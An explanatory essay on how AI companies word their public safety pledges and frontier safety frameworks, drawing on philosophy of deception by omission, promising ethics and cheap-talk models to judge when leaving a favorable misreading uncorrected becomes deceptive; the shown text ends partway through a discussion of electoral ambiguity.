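# Strategic ambiguity in AI companies' public commitments and what it costs in trust

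## What AI companies promise in public, and how firmly

AI companies make public statements about how they will behave, including when they will release a system, what tests it must pass first, when they would stop building, and how much they will spend on safety. Few of these statements are contracts, but people act on them and often take them to be firmer than the company meant. Strategic ambiguity is wording that speakers leave open to several readings because they gain from it. A favorable misunderstanding occurs when an audience settles on a false reading and the mistake benefits the speaker.

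In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, in which outside experts grade AI companies twice a year, listed four leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) that had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. The exact wording of the pledges determines whether those companies broke their word, changed their minds, or never made the promise people thought they had.

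### Frontier models, frameworks and if-then commitments

Most of the pledges concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The term has no fixed measure. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, sets no threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it, and treats the boundary as moving with the technology. A pledge about "frontier models" therefore covers different systems each year, even if its wording stays the same.

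In July 2023, seven companies made pledges to the White House that applied to models more powerful than the best in the industry. Two months later eight more companies signed, and the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The change matters a lot for a company some way behind the leaders, because under the first wording its next flagship might fall outside the pledge altogether.

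A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, introduced the concept in 2023 and compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A typical framework names the capabilities that would pose severe risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It describes how the company will prevent misuse after release and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). It usually also covers the timing of tests, internal or outside oversight, and when the company would stop developing or deploying a model. All twelve had a procedure for changing the framework, but only eight had conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment.

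Most frameworks center on if-then commitments, which are pledges that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea and later led a rewrite of Anthropic's framework, gives an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The company picks a "tripwire" capability, such as advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, and tests whether its models are getting close to it. Once a model has the capability, the company may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A company that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it, which probably means pausing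 development when the warning signs appear. Karnofsky saw the design as a compromise, because people who think the danger is imminent expect it to bring real safeguards soon, while people who think the danger will never come expect it to require little more than some testing.

The companies' own versions are looser, some more than others. Of the three frameworks that Karnofsky compared in 2024, OpenAI's flatly limited deployment to models that scored "medium" risk or below with safeguards in place. Anthropic committed to pause as needed. Google DeepMind wrote that it would put deployment or development on hold or "implement additional protocols", such as better early-warning tests, so it could keep the pledge without pausing anything. In a passage that METR reproduces, xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

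### The main sets of pledges

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight pledges, which the White House published in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The pledges include security testing before release and tools for marking AI-generated content. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024, when Apple joined. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe the wording as often vague and point out that nobody set up a way to monitor what the companies did.

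At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more have joined since. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised that, "in the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds the company itself would set.

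Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Williams and Freund reported the same number in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* in March 2026. The total depends slightly on what qualifies. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, leaves out IBM, which had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers on-device AI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish full frameworks, although both had signed in Seoul (Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu).

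### A ladder of firmness

These texts mix statements of very different strength. The sentences below come from an imaginary company and are all about outside testing before release.

| Rung | Invented sentence | When has the company gone back on it? |
|---|---|---|
| A wish | "We would like to see outside experts test every powerful model before release." | Never, provided it did want this |
| A present intention | "We plan to have outside experts test our next model before release." | Only if it had no such plan when it spoke |
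| A policy revisable with notice | "Under our current policy, outside experts test each model before release. We will announce any change." | If it skips the test while the policy stands, or changes the policy silently |
| An unconditional promise | "We will never release a model that outside experts have not tested." | If it ever releases an untested model, whatever it has announced in the meantime |
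| A legal duty | "The law forbids us to release a model that outside experts have not tested." | If it releases an untested model, and then a court or regulator can penalize it |

Most of the trouble comes from the difference between a policy, which a company can revise, and a promise. While testing is cheap, nobody can tell which one a company has made, because it tests its models either way. Once testing becomes expensive, a company with a policy can announce a new one on Monday and release a model on Tuesday without violating anything, while a company that made a promise needs the people it promised to release it from that promise.

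A commitment is "unconditional" here if the company reserves no right to stop following it. An if-then commitment, which applies only when a model has a dangerous capability, can still be unconditional in this sense if nothing else determines whether it applies. An escape clause, by contrast, lets the company stop following its pledge under certain conditions. How much it weakens the pledge depends on how broad those conditions are and who judges whether they are met.

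Companies and governments call nearly all of these promises "commitments". In the White House text, the signatories commit to testing before release, which is a definite act. They also commit to "prioritizing research" on societal risks, and to developing advanced AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, which is close to what an AI company does anyway. According to Wang and colleagues, the companies said they *intend* to follow the whole list until regulation covers the same issues. Read strictly, that makes even the definite pledges statements of present intention.

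The Seoul text has a similar problem in a more consequential place, the pledge in paragraph IV not to develop or deploy an unsafe model. The opening paragraph allows the signatories' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve, as long as the signatories explain the changes publicly. Because that range includes the pledge, it could just as reasonably be read as a revisable policy as a promise.

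The third major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains statements that vary in firmness. It makes recommendations for the whole industry that the company will "strive" to advance but cannot commit to following alone. It also includes safety goals that are "not hard commitments", commitments that apply only if competitors act likewise, and governance commitments that apply regardless. The policy does not always label these consistently. One table column is headed "our plan as a company", but a footnote calls its contents "commitments". Still, Anthropic marks the differences more openly than it used to, and Williams and Freund credit the document for making the conditional parts easier to see.

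Anthropic dropped its earlier pause pledge in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post explaining the change, Karnofsky writes that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but concedes that it had been easy to get the impression of something more binding. A critic in the comments objected that commitments do not work that way. The critic is right about ordinary usage. Most people hear "we commit to" as a promise, so a company that uses the phrase for a revisable policy gets credit for a promise unless it makes the right to revise equally prominent.

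Some of AI companies' public commitments are slowly becoming legally binding. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary, though California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted comparable rules.

### Who acts on these statements

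In a field where many people worry about the product, a safety pledge can determine where recruits choose to work. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that many people had made career decisions because of Anthropic's pause pledge. The reply was that very few specific cases had come to light, so the scale of this reliance is unknown.

Funders decide whether to invest or donate, and on what terms. Customers decide which company's models to build on. A hospital or ministry signing a multi-year contract has reason to care whether the company's current testing policy will still apply when the contract ends.

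Williams and Freund note that company frameworks have served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. If that pattern holds, companies' statements about their existing practices have a good deal of influence on what the law later requires of them.

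A company's commitments can affect how cautious its rivals are. Karnofsky hoped that if-then commitments would start a "race to the top", with developers competing on safeguards. But many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that they will treat its retreat as an excuse for their own. Some of Anthropic's commitments now apply only when it can be confident that competitors are taking the same precautions, so misreading a competitor's pledge can change how Anthropic acts.

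The public decides how worried to be and whether to press politicians to do more. Wang and colleagues warn that a voluntary pledge can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it is changing nothing.

Vague commitments leave some of these audiences more exposed than others. A large investor can ask for a contract clause and a regulator can sometimes demand documents, but a recruit usually has to rely on the published text and what employees say in conversation. Most of the public will see only a headline containing the word "commits".

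### Ambiguity, vagueness, drift and breach

Suppose a company announces: "We will not release our next model until outside experts have tested it thoroughly."

The sentence is ambiguous because "release" has at least two meanings. It could mean opening the model to the public, or giving access to anyone outside the company, even if only to a few paying business partners. If the partners get the model before the experts do, the company has kept its promise under the first meaning but broken it under the second.

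It is also vague, because "thoroughly" sets no exact threshold. An afternoon of testing is too little and a year is plenty, but nobody can say whether three weeks is enough. Choosing between two definitions would resolve the ambiguity, but somebody would still have to decide how much testing counts as thorough.

Suppose the company clears up both points by stating that release means any access from outside and that the experts get at least thirty days. A year later, it publishes a new version of the pledge that gives them ten. This is drift, a later weakening of a position that was clear when the company stated it. Conduct can also drift, for example if the experts still get their thirty days but with a cut-down copy of the model. Breach is conduct that violates a pledge still in force. If the company gives customers the model on day twelve while the thirty-day rule is still on its website,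 it has breached the rule, and cutting the period to ten days the following week does not undo the breach.

Anthropic's public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 entry in which the company admitted that it had finished a round of model tests three days after a three-month interval ran out. In the same entry, Anthropic called its old definition of the interval ambiguous, clarified it, and extended the interval to six months. Unless the ambiguity excuses it, the company breached its commitment and then openly loosened the rule. Very little was at stake, and Anthropic reported the lapse itself.

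Another entry shows how easily a company can clarify its wording when it wants to. The February 2026 policy set a threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities or only doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic published a clarification within six weeks, choosing the first meaning.

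Anthropic lost almost nothing by making that correction. Cases are harder when people take an ambiguous statement for a promise, the company gains recruits, investment or lighter regulation as a result, and correcting them would put those gains at risk. The central question is when a company that benefits from such a reading, and leaves it uncorrected, deceives its audience. To answer it in a particular case, outsiders also have to work out whether the pledge was ambiguous from the start or was clear at first and weakened later.

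## When leaving a false belief uncorrected is deception

A company that stays silent while people misread its pledge has not lied, at least on the usual definition. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives four conditions for a lie: a person must make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to someone else, and intend that person to believe it. Silence is not a statement unless it works as a signal. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror kept his hand down when the honest answer was to raise it, and the court treated this as a false "no" and therefore as perjury.

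Deception is broader than lying. People can deceive with true sentences or by wearing a wedding ring when they are not married, and some philosophers think people can also deceive by saying nothing.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

Suppose John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Mary has paltered, which means she has used a true statement to create a false impression without lying.

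The philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation explains how John gets from the true sentence to the false belief. People in a conversation normally expect each other to follow certain maxims. Mahon's *Secrets vs. Lies* lists several, including being as informative as the exchange requires, being relevant and avoiding ambiguity. Mary's remark about Valentino's illness is a relevant answer to John's question only if it means that she has not seen him, so John concludes that she hasn't. Grice used the term "implicature" for a message that the hearer infers by assuming that the speaker is cooperating.

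Pledges can also imply things they don't state. Suppose a company has promised that outside experts will test its next model before release. By "release" it means the public launch, and some business partners already have the model. A job candidate asks whether anyone outside the company will get the model before the tests are finished. The recruiter replies, "We've promised not to release it until the experts are done." The reply is true, but as an answer to her question it implies "no", which is false.

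Tense can mislead in a similar way. *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), a review of a book by the philosopher Jennifer Saul, discusses Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky that "There is no improper relationship." If the relationship was over by then, the present-tense statement was true but still misled people about the past. "We have no plans to release an untested model" can similarly mislead people about the future.

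Saul, in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), argues that misleading is no better than lying, apart from a few special contexts, though many people consider it less serious. As Webber (2023) summarizes her argument, the two need not differ in intention or outcome, or even much in means. Seana Shiffrin holds that lying is distinctively wrong, and Barber, in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, sets her case against Saul's. Even if Shiffrin is right and the recruiter did something less bad than lying, the answer was not necessarily acceptable.

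Withholding information can leave people ignorant without giving them a false belief. Mahon divides such withholding into reticence and secrecy. People are reticent when they leave out something the exchange does not call for, such as a serious illness when chatting to a stranger on a plane. They keep a secret when they hold back something they consider relevant. If they hold it back so that the other person will believe something false, Mahon calls it attempted deception rather than keeping a secret.

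A company that refuses to tell a journalist its launch date is keeping a secret, but the journalist knows what she is missing and can ask someone else. The job candidate who mistakenly thinks she understands the pledge has no reason to ask.

### Deceiving by omission

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in *The Intent to Deceive* (1977) that people can deceive by omission as well as by commission. They distinguished four effects on a person's beliefs. A deceiver can bring about or allow each one, which makes eight kinds of deception. The table applies their scheme to a candidate at a company whose business partners get a new model before the experts have finished testing it.

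| Effect on the candidate | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| She acquires a false belief | A recruiter tells her that everybody outside waits for the tests | The company sees this mistake in a draft article and lets her read it uncorrected |
| She keeps a false belief | She begins to doubt it, and a recruiter reassures her | She mentions the belief at her interview, and nobody corrects her |
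| She loses a true belief | The company distracts her so that she forgets what she had read about the partners | The company sees that she is forgetting and does not remind her |
| She goes without a true belief | The company hides the document that describes the partners' access | The company never mentions the partners, about whom she has no view |

Philosophers dispute whether the last two rows describe deception. Mahon thinks they do not, because being ignorant differs from being mistaken. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from thinking it is Riga. Augustine and Aquinas also did not count prudently hiding the truth as deception. Don Fallis, too, reserves the word for false beliefs, but he sees little moral difference, since keeping people ignorant is another way to manipulate what they do.

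A favorable misunderstanding falls in the first two rows because the audience already has a false belief. The remaining dispute is whether merely allowing that belief to continue counts as deception. The encyclopedia entry illustrates Chisholm and Feehan's view with a parent who does not correct a child's belief in Santa Claus. It also describes someone who knows that their company's chief executive was forced out for mismanaging funds, but lets others believe a news story that he resigned over his health.

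Thomas Carson's definition in *Lying and Deception* (2010) is narrower, requiring that a deceiver intentionally cause someone to believe something false or to persist in believing it. Carson thinks withholding information can meet this standard if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. His example is a tax adviser who knows of an exemption that would save her client a lot of money but does not mention it. The client concludes there is nothing more to save, and Carson says the adviser has deceived him.

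In a review of the book *Lying and Deception* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), Mahon doubts that this follows. The adviser had a duty to speak, but that does not show that she intended the client to believe anything false.

Mahon is right that these are separate matters. An adviser who forgot about the exemption let her client down without deceiving him. But suppose she remembered it and kept quiet because she earns a commission on a tax shelter that the exemption would make unnecessary. She wants his mistake to last, and it does because he reasonably takes her silence to mean that no exemption exists. The expectation that Carson describes explains why silence can mislead, and her motive makes it deceptive. This fits the philosopher Joseph Ellin's account, as *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* (University of Arkansas) quotes it, that withholding information is deception if it misleads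 the uninformed person into a false conclusion, and that the agent must want that conclusion if the deception is deliberate. Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, argues that silence may even be a lie where people can construe it as a communication.

Neither Chisholm and Feehan's broadest definition nor the one game theorists use requires intention. The drawback is that they count every unclear speaker as a deceiver. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Steffi tells Paul there is a talk on Friday about "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul assumes she means C. S. Lewis. These definitions would count this as deception, though most people would call it an accident.

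Now suppose that Steffi is organizing the talk and learns on Thursday that Paul and thirty of his friends are coming and expect to hear about the author of the Narnia books. She wants a full room, so she says nothing. Her sentence was innocent when she said it, but from Thursday she is deceiving them by omission, which means intentionally causing or sustaining a false belief by staying silent.

Leaving the mistake uncorrected is deception only if Steffi wants it to last. Foreseeing that it will last is not enough. One way to tell is to ask how she would react if somebody else put up a poster with the full title. If she would be relieved, she was probably just busy, but if she would take the poster down, she was relying on the mistake.

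### What a speaker owes to people who misread a promise

Steffi could put things right by explaining her announcement, but someone who made a promise may owe more than an explanation. William Paley, an English clergyman and philosopher, discusses promises with more than one meaning in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785). He tells the story of the conqueror Temures, now better known as Timur or Tamerlane, who promised the garrison of Sebastia that he would shed no blood if they surrendered. They surrendered, and he buried them alive.

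Temures kept his promise in the sense he privately intended. Paley infers that the speaker's private meaning cannot determine what a promise requires, because people could then raise expectations they never meant to satisfy. The hearer's actual understanding cannot determine it either, because a promiser could then take on obligations he never intended. Paley concludes that a promise binds in the sense in which the promiser believed the hearer accepted it. Temures knew that the garrison expected to live, so his promise required him to spare them.

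Under Paley's rule, what a release pledge commits a company to depends on how the company expected readers to understand it at the time of publication. If its staff expected people to take "release" to mean any outside access, the pledge covers all such access, whatever definition its lawyers had in mind. It covers only the public launch if the staff sincerely assumed that everyone would read it that way.

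The garrison in Paley's example presumably understood the promise one way, but a pledge on a website reaches engineers, investors and reporters, who may understand it differently from one another, and the company may know this. Paley's rule also fixes the meaning of a promise at the time it is made, so it does not cover a misunderstanding the company discovers a year later. Nor does it apply to a mere plan or a revisable policy.

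T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) treats promising as one part of a general responsibility for the expectations people create in others. His narrowest principle, which Lee's *Scanlon's Principle M* reproduces in full, forbids getting people to do something by leading them to expect a return you don't intend to provide, when you can foresee that they will suffer a significant loss. A company violates this principle if it attracts staff by pledging tests it does not plan to run, but not if it sincerely planned the tests or just described them badly.

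Two of Scanlon's principles apply even when nobody has made a promise. The principle of due care requires speakers to take care not to lead others into reasonable but false expectations about what the speakers will do, if they have good reason to believe that those people would lose significantly by relying on the expectations. Under the principle of loss prevention, speakers who have intentionally or negligently created such an expectation must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss.

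Suppose a company announces, "We plan to have outside experts test our next model before release." An engineer who cares about outside testing accepts a job there and plans to resign from her current one in April. In March the company drops the plan. It never promised her the tests and may be free to cancel them, but loss prevention requires it to tell her before she resigns. If the company waits until May, a warning will be too late to prevent her loss, and the company may have to do something more expensive, such as running the tests after all.

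The principle of fidelity covers promises proper. If A deliberately assures B, who wants the assurance, that A will do something, and both understand what is going on, then A must do it unless B agrees otherwise or A has a special justification. Pomona College's course notes *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023) explain what fidelity adds to Scanlon's other principles with his story of the guilty secret. A man asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have acted the same way without the promise, so he loses nothing by relying on it. The other principles would let you tell the story if you warned him that he was mistaken about your intentions, but fidelity requires you to keep the secret.

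*Scanlon on Promising* argues that Scanlon's account, like every theory that traces the wrong of breaking a promise to the expectations the promise creates, runs into a logical impasse. In a familiar version of this objection, B can feel assured only if B already thinks A is obliged to perform, but A's obligation is supposed to come from B's assurance. If this objection is right, fidelity needs a different foundation. Due care and loss prevention are much less vulnerable to it, because they concern the harm people suffer by relying on false expectations and do not have to explain why promises bind.

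A company's duty to its audience therefore depends on how firm its statement was. If it made a promise and knew how people understood it, it must keep the promise as they understood it or get their consent not to. If it stated a plan or a revisable policy, it can usually meet its duty by warning people in time.

### Five questions about a silent speaker

None of these philosophers offers a checklist, but their arguments suggest five questions to ask about a speaker who left a false belief alone.

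1. Did the speaker know about the belief?
2. Did the speaker help cause it?
3. Did the speaker gain from it?
4. Did the speaker know that other people were relying on it?
5. Did the speaker have a cheap way to correct it?

Deception by omission requires knowledge, because nobody can intend to prolong a belief they do not know exists. This requirement is harder to apply to a company than to a person, since a recruiter may know how candidates read the pledge while the people who wrote it do not. It seems fair to say that the company knows once someone with the authority to change the text knows. If managers avoid asking how people read the pledge because they suspect the answer, the company's ignorance does little to excuse it.

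Speakers usually have a duty to correct a false belief when they helped cause it. Scanlon's principle of loss prevention applies to people who led others to expect something, and an audience that heard a company's pledge will naturally look to that company for corrections. A speaker who didn't contribute to the mistake may still have to correct it because of their role, as the tax adviser does. Chisholm and Feehan would count deliberate silence as deception even without such a role. Carson's narrower view is more plausible here, because otherwise a café owner who hears a false rumor that a film star eats there would be deceiving her customers by not denying it.

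A speaker's gain from a false belief is mainly evidence of motive. A company can profit from a false belief that it would happily correct, and parents deceive their children about Santa Claus without profiting. But when a speaker knows about a profitable false belief and could easily correct it, a long silence has few innocent explanations.

Reliance affects how serious the silence is, but not whether it is deceptive, because people can be deceived about something they never act on. Reliance also brings in Scanlon's principles, which apply when people stand to lose something significant.

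The burden of correcting a false belief must include only the work involved, such as writing a sentence, getting it approved and answering the questions that follow. If it also included losing the benefits of the mistake, a company that profited more would have a better excuse for not correcting it. For a company that already maintains a public policy page, the work is often small, as it was when Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI progress.

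A speaker's silence about a false belief is deceptive if the speaker knew about the belief, had either helped cause it or held a role in which people expected a correction, and kept quiet so that the belief would last. Outsiders can rarely observe that purpose, so it is important evidence if the speaker gained from the belief and could easily have corrected it. Silence is negligent if the speaker did not know about the belief but should have, and people stood to lose by it. The negligence is more culpable if the speaker knew and did not bother to correct it. A speaker who knew about the belief but neither helped cause it nor held such a role is at worst ungenerous.

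### One pledge at three companies

Three hypothetical companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, publish the same sentence: "We will not release our next model until outside experts have tested it." All three then give the model to paying business partners while the tests are still running.

Alder's staff meant the pledge to cover only the public launch. A month after the pledge, the head of recruitment tells the executives that candidates think nobody outside the company will have the model before the tests are over, and that several have turned down other offers because of this. Someone drafts a footnote explaining that partners will get the model earlier, but the executives decide against adding it because hiring is going well.

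The answer to all five questions is yes, and the executives' reason for rejecting the footnote shows that they wanted the mistake to last. Alder is deceiving its candidates by omission, even though the original sentence was an honest attempt to describe its plans. Under Paley's rule, Alder may not owe the candidates a delay in the partners' access, because it learned only after publishing the pledge how they understood it. It would owe them that delay if the executives had expected the misreading when they published. Under Scanlon's principle of loss prevention, Alder owes the candidates a warning before they give anything up.

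Birch's staff also meant the public launch, and they have used "release" that way for so long that nobody wonders how outsiders will take it. Candidates misread the pledge just as they did at Alder, and Birch gains just as much, but nobody at Birch knows this. Birch is therefore not deceiving anyone in the sense that requires intention. It is negligent, because a company that uses a safety pledge to recruit has good reason to check that candidates understand it, and asking a few of them would have revealed the problem.

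That verdict can change even if Birch does nothing. If a candidate writes to ask about the partners and her email reaches the person responsible for the pledge, Birch then knows about the misunderstanding. A few weeks of silence might be ordinary slowness, but Birch would be in Alder's position if it stayed silent through an entire hiring season after somebody had pointed out how useful the misunderstanding is.

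Cedar added a second sentence to its pledge: "By release we mean the public launch, and business partners may get the model earlier." A popular blogger quotes only the first sentence, and some of his readers get the wrong idea. Cedar's press officer sees the post and recognizes the mistake, from which Cedar probably gains a little, but does not send the one email that could correct it. This silence is ungenerous but not deceptive, because Cedar has done what due care requires and anyone who follows the blogger's link will find the truth. If Cedar put the blogger's summary in a job advertisement, however, it would be using the mistake to recruit people, and that would be deception by commission.

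### Are hearers responsible for their own inferences?

A company in Alder's position might reply that it never told anyone the partners would wait, and that the candidates inferred this themselves. A character in the dialogue *The Snakish Cunning of the Saints* defends this view, arguing that a liar makes you believe something false, while someone who merely deceives you lets you make the error yourself, so the error is up to you.

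Ordinary communication depends on inference more than the argument implies. John had to go beyond Mary's literal words to understand her at all, and she was counting on him to do that. A hearer can also be partly responsible without the speaker being any less responsible. A candidate who never asked what "release" meant was perhaps careless, but Alder's executives knew about her mistake and decided to keep it going.

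Still, the objection has some force when the inference is poor. Due care protects only reasonable expectations, and someone who ignored Cedar's second sentence has a weak complaint against Cedar. What is reasonable depends partly on the audience. An investor with a lawyer should notice that "release" has no definition, but a graduate looking for her first job may not, so a company that addresses both has to write for the graduate as well.

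Alder's executives cannot use the more cynical defense that everyone discounts corporate pledges, because their own head of recruitment has told them that candidates believe the pledge and are turning down jobs as a result. Carson describes two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate the highest price they would pay, and who each know that the other does so. He argues that they do not lie, because neither is guaranteeing the truth of what they say. If audiences treated AI companies' pledges this way, they would form no false belief for the companies to gain from.

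### Must a company correct every rumor?

The five questions do not require a company to find and correct every false story about itself, which would be impossible. A company has no duty to search the internet for misreadings of its pledge, although due care may require it to ask a few of the people it is recruiting how they understand the pledge. It seldom needs to correct people individually, because a sentence next to the original pledge will reach most of those who are about to rely on it, and the company can tell its recruiters to mention the point.

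A hasty correction may introduce a new ambiguity, so a company may reasonably want a few days to agree on the wording. In the meantime, it can stop repeating the sentence that people misread.

The duty grows if a company chooses which rumors to correct. Some companies respond to hostile errors within hours, as they are entitled to do. People who notice this will reasonably assume that a story the company leaves alone is accurate. If the company then leaves a flattering error in place for a year, it has created the kind of expectation Carson describes, and it may owe people a correction even if it did not start the rumor.

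## Why organizations keep statements open to several readings

Alder's staff chose the word "release" without noticing that outsiders might understand it differently. Organizations also choose ambiguous wording on purpose, and researchers in communication, economics and political science have explained what they gain from it.

### Eisenberg's case for ambiguity

In a 1984 article, the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg disputed the assumption that organizations work best when they communicate clearly. He argued that people in organizations have several, often conflicting goals. A manager who wants to announce a plan, keep the peace and stay free to change course may do better with a sentence that each group can read in its own way.

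Eisenberg called keeping statements open to several readings "strategic ambiguity." Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara (2023) explain in *Ambiguity in Organization Theory* that he thought ambiguity depends on more than wording. It also depends on how far speakers have narrowed the possible interpretations and whether hearers arrive at the intended one. A detailed technical document can therefore be as ambiguous as a slogan.

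He thought ambiguity helps people with different aims cooperate, because they can agree on an abstract sentence when they would not agree on a detailed one. Suppose a company's safety staff want the power to block a launch and its sales staff want a fixed date. Both groups can accept "We will launch responsibly" and keep working without settling who decides. Cappellaro and colleagues describe a merger in which the drafters deliberately removed details about the services at each site so that people would be comfortable signing.

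Open wording also makes it easier to change practices later. A company that has promised only "thorough" testing can cut the tests from thirty days to ten without rewording its pledge, and its staff can feel that nothing fundamental has changed.

Finally, ambiguity protects speakers who already have a good reputation. Listeners interpret an unclear message based on what they already think of the speaker, so a trusted speaker gets the benefit of the doubt. An unclear statement is also easier to disown, because the speaker can reject any reading that becomes awkward and blame the listener for it. Berstler, a language scholar whose work features in MIT's *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, points out that this can work even when the speaker's intent is obvious to everyone.

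According to Cappellaro and colleagues, vague goals help an organization launch a change but are less useful when people have to carry it out. At the cooperative described in *The Burden of Ambiguity*, vague bylaws let members reinterpret their goals and make necessary changes, but vague job descriptions left key positions dysfunctional and led to a crisis.

Eisenberg's argument is mostly about what works for the organization and leaves out the people who rely on its messages. Paul and Strbiak considered those people in *The Ethics of Strategic Ambiguity* (1997), questioning what the practice means for an organization's various stakeholders. The question is most pressing in a crisis, when the organization has a lot to lose by speaking plainly.

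Ulmer and Sellnow proposed a standard in the same year, after studying the tobacco industry. They accept ambiguity that offers alternative views based on complete and unbiased information, but not ambiguity that uses partial information to make it harder for people to judge for themselves. By that standard, a company may say "We will launch responsibly" if it also publishes its test results and says who can stop a launch, but not if it is holding back a failed test.

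### One statement for two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows something that two audiences do not. It adds a second audience to a problem Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel had studied with one. Cheap talk means messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified when sent. In one example, a boss knows which of two employees will be promoted but wants both to stay. If he credibly names the winner, the other employee leaves, but if he reveals nothing and both like their chances, both stay.

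An AI company can be in the same position if it wants both safety-minded recruits and growth-minded investors. Suppose the company is either cautious and will delay a launch if a safety test fails, or fast and will launch anyway. The company knows which type it is, but outsiders think the two are equally likely. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a recruit gains 3 by joining a cautious company, 2 by staying away from a fast one, and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability that the company is cautious, her expected gain is 3*p* from joining and 2(1 − *p*) from staying away, so she joins if *p* is above 0.4. Investors gain 3 by investing in a fast company, 2 by avoiding a cautious one, and nothing otherwise, so they invest if *p* is below 0.6. The company wants both groups, but a cautious company values the recruits at 6 and the investment at 4, while a fast company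 values the recruits at 4 and the investment at 6.

| Public statement | Recruits | Investors | Gain to a cautious company | Gain to a fast company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We will delay the launch if a safety test fails." | Join | Stay away | 6 | 4 |
| "We will launch in June whatever the tests show." | Stay away | Invest | 4 | 6 |
| "We will launch responsibly." | Join | Invest | 10 | 10 |

The vague statement leaves *p*, the probability that the company is cautious, at 0.5, which is high enough for the recruits and low enough for the investors. A clear statement either way would lose one of the two groups. Recruits cannot infer from the vagueness that the company is fast, because a cautious company gains just as much from being vague.

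Vagueness works here only because *p* lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If outsiders put it at 0.3, a vague statement would attract only the investors, and a cautious company would do better to speak clearly and get the recruits. At 0.7, a fast company would do better to speak clearly and get the investors. Vagueness also fails with choosier audiences. If recruits needed *p* to be above 0.6 and investors needed it to be below 0.4, a vague company with *p* at 0.5 would attract neither group.

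Vagueness benefits the company but leaves its audiences worse off. A recruit can expect to gain 1.5 if the company is vague, but 2.5 if it truthfully says which kind it is. The clear statements in the table are believable because both audiences hear them. A fast company would tell recruits in private that it was cautious, but if it told the same lie in public, it would lose the investors, whom it values more. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and they note that a speaker who prefers to stay inscrutable may refuse to speak in public. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, a laboratory experiment by Battaglini and Makarov, found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes how a speaker communicates with the first.

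Nobody in this model has a false belief, because the recruits know that they are gambling at even odds. A favorable misunderstanding arises only if people assume that an ambiguous statement means what they would like it to mean, and research on elections gives some idea of when they do.

### Why candidates stay vague

*The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (Tomz and Van Houweling, 2009) summarizes Kenneth Shepsle's 1972 model, which treats a vague candidate as a lottery over possible policies. In the model, an incumbent with a known position faces a challenger who can stay vague. If the challenger's position is, on average, the same as the incumbent's, voters who dislike risk prefer the incumbent, while those who like risk prefer the challenger, who might turn out to be closer to their own views. The challenger can therefore win risk-seeking voters by being vague, except those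 who already agree exactly with the incumbent and have nothing to gain.

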